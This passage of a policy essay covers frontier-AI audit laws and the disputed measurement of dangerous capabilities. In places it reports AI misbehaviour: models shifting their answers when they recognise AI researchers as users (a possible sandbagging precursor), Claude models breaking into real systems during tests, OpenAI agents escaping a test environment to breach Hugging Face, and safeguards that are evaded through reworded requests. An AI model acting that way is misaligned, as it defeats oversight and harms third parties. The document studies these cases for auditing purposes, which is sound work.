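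Better training methods will make this worse if the threshold doesn't change. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. But Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Both could happen, because companies may keep training larger models while smaller ones become dangerous. Such counts depend on outside estimates of training compute, however, and Kaplan wrote that the public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

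Outsiders can't easily check which developers the Illinois law covers, because the transparency reports it requires don't have to include how much compute a model took. If a developer is missing from the state's list, its models may all be below the threshold, or it may not have filed. New York City has the same problem with employers who publish no audit.

Coverage could instead depend on what a model can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules that are "capability-based". Such rules would cover a dangerous model even if it was trained with little compute. But officials would need an agreed test of dangerous capabilities before they could determine who needs an audit, and experts dispute those tests. Spending is much easier to check because it already appears in audited company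 accounts. A legislature could require every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI development to have its most capable models audited, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill sorts larger developers into two tiers based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

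| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue | More than $500 million in a year | More than $50 million in 36 months | More than $5 billion in 36 months |
| AI spending | No minimum | At least $1 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |
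| Outside review | Yearly audit | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, plus an assessment at least every six months |
| Main question for the reviewer | Did the developer meet its framework and reporting duties? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Did the developer follow its framework, and is it adequate? |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million a day for each violation | $1 million a day for each violation |

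The spending test would cover a young company that Illinois would not, such as one that has spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned only $60 million. But the bill also keeps the compute threshold. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold by regulation, but lowering it would require another law from Congress. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold.

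The yearly audit is similar to the Illinois one, with the same limits on financial interests and fees. The bill would also give the auditor access to personnel and systems, and a developer that redacts a published report would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The bill partly addresses vague frameworks by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Developer A in the example could still pass if those requirements aren't specific enough.

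### Judging whether the risk is acceptable

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

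The Illinois audit has no criterion of this kind, which concerns the model's effects rather than the developer's promises. In its simplest form, the test is whether

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability that the model contributes to a catastrophe, and L is the loss if it does. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The risk is acceptable if p is below 2%. A verifier who estimates p at 0.5% will approve the safeguards, and one who estimates it at 4% will reject them. Neither can point to a record of similar catastrophes to show that the other is wrong.

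The test also allows more useful models to be more dangerous. If the benefits were $200 billion, the same catastrophe would be acceptable at any probability below 20%, which is presumably not what the sponsors intend. The bill doesn't specify how to value deaths or whether benefits to the developer count.

It leaves much of the measuring to the organisations that apply for licences. Each applicant submits a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate before granting a licence. As in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, an official who can't measure the risk must judge someone else's method of measuring it.

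The bill limits the developer's influence over what the government sees. The verification organization submits its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Officials can read the unredacted report and its supporting materials, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad. If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could suspend the model's development or use. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have no comparable enforcement power to back their findings.

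Two provisions could weaken the scheme. The first would let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed organisation only over death or serious injury, and would require clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them, but this much protection means a careless organisation risks little more than its licence. The second would delay the assessment duty until at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organisation with room for a client. If no applicant has adequate methods, very large developers will face only the yearly audit.

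### What would happen to the Illinois audit

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits related to catastrophic risk. If it passed soon, it would probably displace the Illinois audit before the first reports came out, though lawyers could argue about whether an obligation already in state law counts as "new". The bill's preemption section has no end date, while an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

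Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal regime instead of the state's, but only if the federal regime requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The laws in California and New York have no such condition, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The Illinois condition would keep some audit in place if Congress passed a federal law without preemption. The Trump administration could challenge the Illinois act in court, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers it more vulnerable than the other state laws because of the audit requirement.

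The federal bill is still a proposal. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### California, New York State and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but neither law requires an audit. The New York legislature originally included an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. California may yet add one through the proposed Assure Act, which Engadget reported on in December 2026.

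The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, relies on evaluating the models themselves. Developers that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Crowell & Moring put the EU's compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, so it would cover many models that fall below the Illinois threshold.

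An Illinois auditor checks the developer against its written promises and could conclude, without running any tests, that it kept them all. An evaluator under the code could discover a dangerous capability that the developer never promised to look for, but has to choose the tests and interpret the results with no common threshold for what is too dangerous.

### Supporters and critics

The best argument for the Illinois audit is that it could expose a developer that skipped a promised safety test, even if experts don't agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities. Developers already make safety promises, and competition gives them reasons to break those promises when a release is running late. The law firm Akerman observes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. It compares the Illinois act to securities law, in which the state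 requires disclosure and leaves the judgement to others. That comparison is limited because investors can compare companies using common accounting rules, while each AI developer sets the rules in its own framework.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reported. The objection is fair for an audit against a vague framework, but much less so for an audit against a precise one. It applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, who would have to weigh benefits against catastrophes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* similarly argues that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist.

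Supporters of licensed verifiers expect the market to develop those methods. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to create a competitive market of verifiers while AI capabilities outpace the means of controlling them. Demand for audits would fund research into better tests. New York City's experience suggests some caution, because a market for bias audits developed there without agreement on what a good audit is.

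OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In September 2026 OpenAI also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Their support suggests that these two leading developers expect to manage the cost of an audit, and the Illinois version lets them write most of the rules. But a company that already tests carefully also gains if its competitors have to prove that they do too, so the developers' support doesn't show that the audits will be weak.

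OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* also calls for federal law to replace state rules on the same risks once a comprehensive national framework exists. A single standard would spare developers from preparing for several different audits, but it would also end the chance to compare them. If Illinois audited whether developers kept their promises while another state required direct tests of the same models, the public could see which approach found more problems.

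## Why measures of dangerous capabilities are disputed

The Illinois act lets each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under either law, someone has to infer from a model's test results what could happen in the world. Experts often accept the results but disagree about what can be inferred from them.

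### From a test score to a catastrophe

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. To conclude from this score that the model is too dangerous to release, a developer has to accept every claim in the table.

| Step | Claim | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Task result | The model answered 80% of the questions correctly | Its training data may have contained some of the answers |
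| Ability | The model can solve problems that come up in virology work | Laboratory problems may be unlike exam questions |
| Help to an attacker | A person who wants to cause harm would get further with the model than without it | That person may not know what to ask, or may not need the help |
| Likelihood of harm | A successful attack becomes more likely | Few people may try, and other obstacles remain |
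| Threshold | The added risk is too high to accept | Nobody has agreed how much is too high |

A low score leaves as much room for argument, because the model might do better with tools or instructions that the tester didn't provide.

### Biology exams and a laboratory trial

Question-based tests are quick and cheap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But these benchmarks don't test manual skill. Experts also write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know which question to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

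Hong and colleagues tried to measure directly how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Using harmless materials, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

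The primary outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

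The models made no significant difference to the primary outcome, or to any single task, when the researchers counted all the participants. Other results favored the models. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis that the researchers added afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

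A sceptic can point out that one group had four successes and the other had five. Someone more worried can answer that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without them, and both groups did far worse. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. I think the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on novices and weak evidence about anything smaller.

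The trial's design could also lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the risk. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a success doesn't show that a novice could manage a whole project. But 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and some barely used the models at all. More practised users might have benefited more, although heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells in this trial. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

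Even in a trial this careful, the researchers had to lower the threshold for success after the laboratory work had ended. They cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They didn't yet know who had used the models, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favor a result. Developers that test their own models usually don't have this safeguard.

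The trial's largest limitation is that participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Running a new trial for every model would be hard because the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and Anthropic released two successive versions of its most capable model ten weeks apart in the autumn of 2026.

### How Anthropic classed its later models

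Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, placed the model above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2. This is consistent with the trial, which tested older models on people who mostly had less training.

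In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which expert teams used the model to prepare reports on demanding scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

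A developer that set its threshold by time saved might conclude that the model was close to CB-2 or past it, while one that looked at feasibility would conclude that it was well short. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's classification but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would reveal a sudden jump in capabilities in advance. He worries that these models fail in particular ways and that someone will eventually find a way around the failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists sudden changes in capabilities as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

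### Twelve successes in twelve runs

One widely used kind of hacking test has already produced such a jump. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them without human help. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

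It is harder to say what the models would do outside the simulation:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore concern what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.
- The network had automated defences but no security staff, so the test couldn't show whether anyone would have caught the intruder.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this as starting with a foothold already in place.
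- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, whereas the biology trial tested that kind of help directly.

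If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, as seems likely, the error doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded and it failed. But the error does make it harder to judge how secure a network these models could enter from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

The size of the jump also depends on the test. The security company Irregular gave two of these models 226 separate hacking challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That improvement is large, but far smaller than a jump from 0% to 100%.

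Both results can be right. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, the model will complete the whole attack about 1% of the time. If its chance at each step rises to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99% it will succeed 82% of the time. A tester who counts only complete attacks will see almost no success for a long time and then a sharp rise, while one who scores each step will see steady progress. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but testers who want early warning should probably record partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did.

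### The burden of proof inside a threshold

OpenAI calls its highest level of hacking ability "Critical". A model can reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. A critic could reply that a network without defenders isn't a hardened target, and OpenAI's definition leaves this unclear.

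Definitions like this also need a rule for unclear evidence. In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. Anthropic was also uncertain about Mythos 5.1, but kept it in the lower class for biology. The same ambiguous results could therefore put a model above the threshold at a company that must rule danger out, but below it at a company that must establish danger. An auditor who checks a model against a developer's threshold needs to know which rule the developer uses.

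### What a failed attempt proves

A model that succeeds at a task can do it, at least under those conditions, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have brought out its full ability. According to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time, a larger text allowance, or different prompts.

A model can also fail every run of a test by chance, so such a result calls for caution. Suppose a model fails in 20 independent runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 14%, so the tester can't rule out that the model succeeds once in every eight attempts.

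| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of failing every attempt in a 20-attempt test. It has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168, and at that price 100 attempts would cost $16,800. However, attempts on a real network might alert its owners, and each attempt in a biology laboratory could take weeks.

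These bounds apply only to the setup the tester used. A thousand failures with a bad prompt are mostly evidence about the prompt. When AISI studied whether 17 text models would admit to being AI, the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, and the choice of model explained 10–18%. Admitting to being AI is not a dangerous capability, but the results of a capability test that uses a single wording could also depend heavily on that wording.

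More elicitation isn't always better, because a tester with an unlimited budget and a team of specialists may bring out an ability that no plausible attacker could use. The right amount depends on whether the developer is worried about a lone novice, a criminal group or a government, and experts also disagree about which of these to consider. A developer that wants its model to stay below the threshold it has set has a reason not to try very hard to bring out the model's abilities.

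### Models that respond to who is asking

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study for Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that gives some reason to doubt this. Coding assistants often show the model the user's email address, and the researchers examined whether the user's identity affects the model's behavior.

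Researchers invented or borrowed 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 unknown people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. They gave Claude models the same four kinds of task under each identity. The models had to predict their own behavior in a dilemma, estimate their chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a borderline harmful request.

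When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It also graded slightly more harshly. The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI companies, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity, and 22 became less confident about their own behavior.

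The models' written reasoning rarely showed any of this. In the main experiment, the model mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user much more often, one of them in 64% of cases. An auditor who reads a recent model's reasoning is therefore less likely to notice the effect.

The study doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities from testers. Claude estimated its chance of solving the problems but didn't attempt them, the average effects were small, and well-known AI people got about as many outright refusals as anyone else. Zhong and colleagues describe the behavior as a possible precursor to deliberate underperformance in tests, which would be much more serious. Unknown people with AI employers produced smaller changes in the same direction as the well-known ones. For now, the study gives auditors a practical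 reason to vary the names and accounts they use. Evaluators who work inside a company, on its equipment, may be especially easy for a model to recognise.

Auditors could instead examine samples of real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objected that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right to me. Real use can show how a model normally behaves, but by the time a catastrophic ability appears in real use, it's too late for a warning.

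### Fairness and catastrophe compared

Measures of dangerous capabilities are disputed largely because researchers cannot give a model to would-be attackers and see how much harm they cause. Researchers instead use students, harmless viruses and simulated companies, and disagree about how well these represent real attacks. Perfect records of attacks, with and without a model's help, would settle much of this dispute. They would not settle the dispute over hiring tools, because a city with perfect records on every applicant would still have to choose between fairness criteria that no imperfect tool can meet at the same time.

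The number of attackers and their intentions are even harder to observe than their chances of success. Two experts might agree that a model would multiply a group's chance of carrying out a biological attack by 1.4, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 in 10,000, but one might expect two groups a year to try and the other 200. The first expert would estimate that the model adds about a 1 in 12,500 chance of an attack each year, and the second about 1 in 125, a difference that a better laboratory trial could not resolve.

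Hacking is somewhat easier to study, because attacks are common and most aren't catastrophic. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords. Investigators can learn from such cases how attackers use AI in practice, but not much about rare attacks, such as one on a national power grid. This case also shows that harm can depend as much on poor security as on the model's ability.

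A legislature can't end this dispute by choosing a metric. If Congress chose a virology exam as its measure of danger, scores on the exam might not predict danger at all. Even with better evidence, people would still have to make a value judgment about how much extra risk is acceptable.

### Capabilities measured well enough to act on

An imperfect test is good enough for a decision if the remaining doubts wouldn't change that decision. Because of the caveats about Zero Energy, we don't know how an Astra model would fare against a well-defended company, but it's hard to think of an answer that would justify offering its full hacking ability to everyone. Constantin reports that after the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, without waiting for a test with active defenders.

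Developers have acted on their measurements too. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards. When it tested attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic offers one model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and hacking safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

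Acting early has drawbacks. Anthropic admits that its hacking safeguards for Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests, so a security engineer may lose help with ordinary work. Safeguards also need measuring, and OpenAI's 91.5% figure depends on which attempts it tried. If each reworded request independently had an 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. Monitoring and account bans should lower that chance, but a more inventive user could raise it.

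Auditors can also be much more confident in reporting that a model has shown a dangerous ability than in reporting that it lacks one, because a failed attempt proves less than a successful one.

Zero Energy may not be useful for long. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so a more capable successor can't improve on their success rate. AISI could compare how quickly and cheaply models finish, or build a harder test, but Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra models AISI tried on it succeeded.

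## Ways to audit a frontier developer while the measures are disputed

In October 2026, three researchers at METR published an opinion that a pass mark could not express, because they agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe but found the company's argument for that conclusion inadequate.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic made the argument in an August risk report on the models it had in July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of that report and call their review relatively lightweight. They didn't have the near-employee access that Anthropic began giving METR staff in August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted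 any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

They considered whether the risk was low and whether the report showed this. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and to a much lesser extent because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

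### Why the reasons matter

Risk can be low for different reasons, some of them temporary. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if it is misaligned, can do serious damage and gets past the safeguards. The table gives invented chances for two developers.

| | Model is misaligned | It is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, now | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
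| Developer B, now | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Developer B, after a more capable release | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

If the pass mark were 1%, both developers would pass today. Only an auditor who published their reasons would warn readers that B's result depended on its model being weak. METR's opinion of Anthropic's July models was closer to B's case than to A's.

A reasoned opinion can be short. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's review in a ten-word section heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which includes both the objection to the method and the agreement that risk is low.

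### Five designs

Auditors can do useful work at a frontier developer without first agreeing on how to measure danger. The main audit designs differ in what the auditor needs and how they can fail, and one audit can combine several.

| Design | What the auditor needs | What readers get | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance | The developer's stated procedures and records of what it did | A list of promises kept and broken | Vague promises are easy to keep |
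| Verifying claims | Specific claims and the data behind them | A finding on each claim | A claim can be accurate but misleading |
| Reviewing a safety argument | The developer's whole case, with its evidence | An opinion on each step and on the conclusion | The developer chose which threats to discuss |
| Running the auditor's own tests | Models, computing power and time | Results the developer didn't produce | A test that finds no danger proves little |
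| Using several auditors | Separate teams with similar access | A range of opinions, with reasons | The teams may share a blind spot |

The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance check.

### Verifying what a company says

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a company's claim about its own records can be wrong, even though such claims should be the easiest to verify. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online.

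The scan missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, before METR had checked anything. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents as serious as the four. An auditor who rechecked only the original 141,000 transcripts could have confirmed the count of three incidents.

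An accurate claim can still give the wrong impression. The public version of Anthropic's August report said AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An auditor who could only mark sentences true or false would probably have accepted the public wording.

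In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra writes that no company has made public safety claims that adequately cover the important questions, and that the claims companies do make are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" and would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do.

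### Reviewing a safety argument

A structured argument gives the auditor more to check, because the developer has to show how its evidence supports its conclusion. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report makes eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

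The reviewer can ask what probabilities those words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5%. Two readers could accept both claims and still reach risk estimates that differ more than sevenfold.

A reviewer can also check whether the reasons given for a claim are independent, since independent reasons support it more strongly. Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four narrower claims about its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken more than one of the four claims at once.

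In this design, the developer chooses what the audit examines. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its threat modeling is sufficient, so the company judged for itself whether it had considered every important danger. A reviewer who goes through the argument line by line may never think of a danger the company missed.

Reviewers sometimes reject a developer's argument. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. A review can also prompt changes. METR (2026) assessed the February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then received a revised version in March and expected Anthropic to update the public one to match. Because a report can change in this way, readers need to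 know which version an opinion covers.

### Running tests and comparing auditors

An auditor who runs tests doesn't have to accept the developer's choice of evidence, but usually still needs the developer's permission. When OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR investigated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the researchers couldn't query the main model involved. Without querying the model, researchers can reconstruct an incident from records but can't rerun it to see how often the model would do the same thing.

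One auditor can also assess several companies on the same question. In a pilot exercise reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, covering the same four weeks at each company. If each company had hired its own auditor, readers couldn't have told whether a difference in findings came from the company or the auditor.

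Having several teams audit the same company can show how much their judgments differ. Suppose three teams put the chance that a model causes a catastrophe within a year at 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%. The average is about 1.5%, which none of them believes. Publishing all three figures with the assumptions behind them would be more useful, since one team may have assumed that the company would notice an attack within hours. The drawback is that the company can accurately cite the audit for 0.1% while its critics cite it for 4%.

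A report signed by several organisations doesn't necessarily contain several independent opinions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten AI safety institutes. In each exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models. Kenya's contribution was substantial, but it wasn't a second audit, and the published record doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests.

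### What access, data and computing power buy

Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and companies usually resist. Goyal and colleagues looked at whether auditors could make do with more data or computing power instead. They built simulated audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, plays the auditor. They then varied three things:

- access, from the model's answers alone, to its numerical scores, to more and more of its internal layers
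- data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make
- computing power, which they represented by the size of the probe.

They repeated this for three audit tasks and measured how well the probe did with each combination.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and computing power |
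| Detect whether a developer swapped in the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early layers |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first step of access to the internal layers, with modest gains from data and computing power |

The contrast between the first two tasks makes sense because an auditor who wants to know how often a tool selects men and women can ask it about more people. If both rates are near 50%, the difference between them has a standard error of about ten percentage points with 50 queries per group and one point with 5,000. More queries help much less if the developer is swapping responses, because each false response can look normal.

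On some tasks, an auditor can trade one resource for another. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries for a fairness audit, but that would be a poor substitute in an audit meant to detect cheating. Extra access sometimes didn't help when the probe had to detect kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, while extra computing power still did.

The experiments are much simpler than a real audit. Most of the models were tiny classifiers, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. A better probe might also achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what those resources allow. They are good evidence that the access an auditor needs depends on the task, but a legislator can't use them to decide how many queries or layers to require at Anthropic or OpenAI.

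### The AI Assurance Levels

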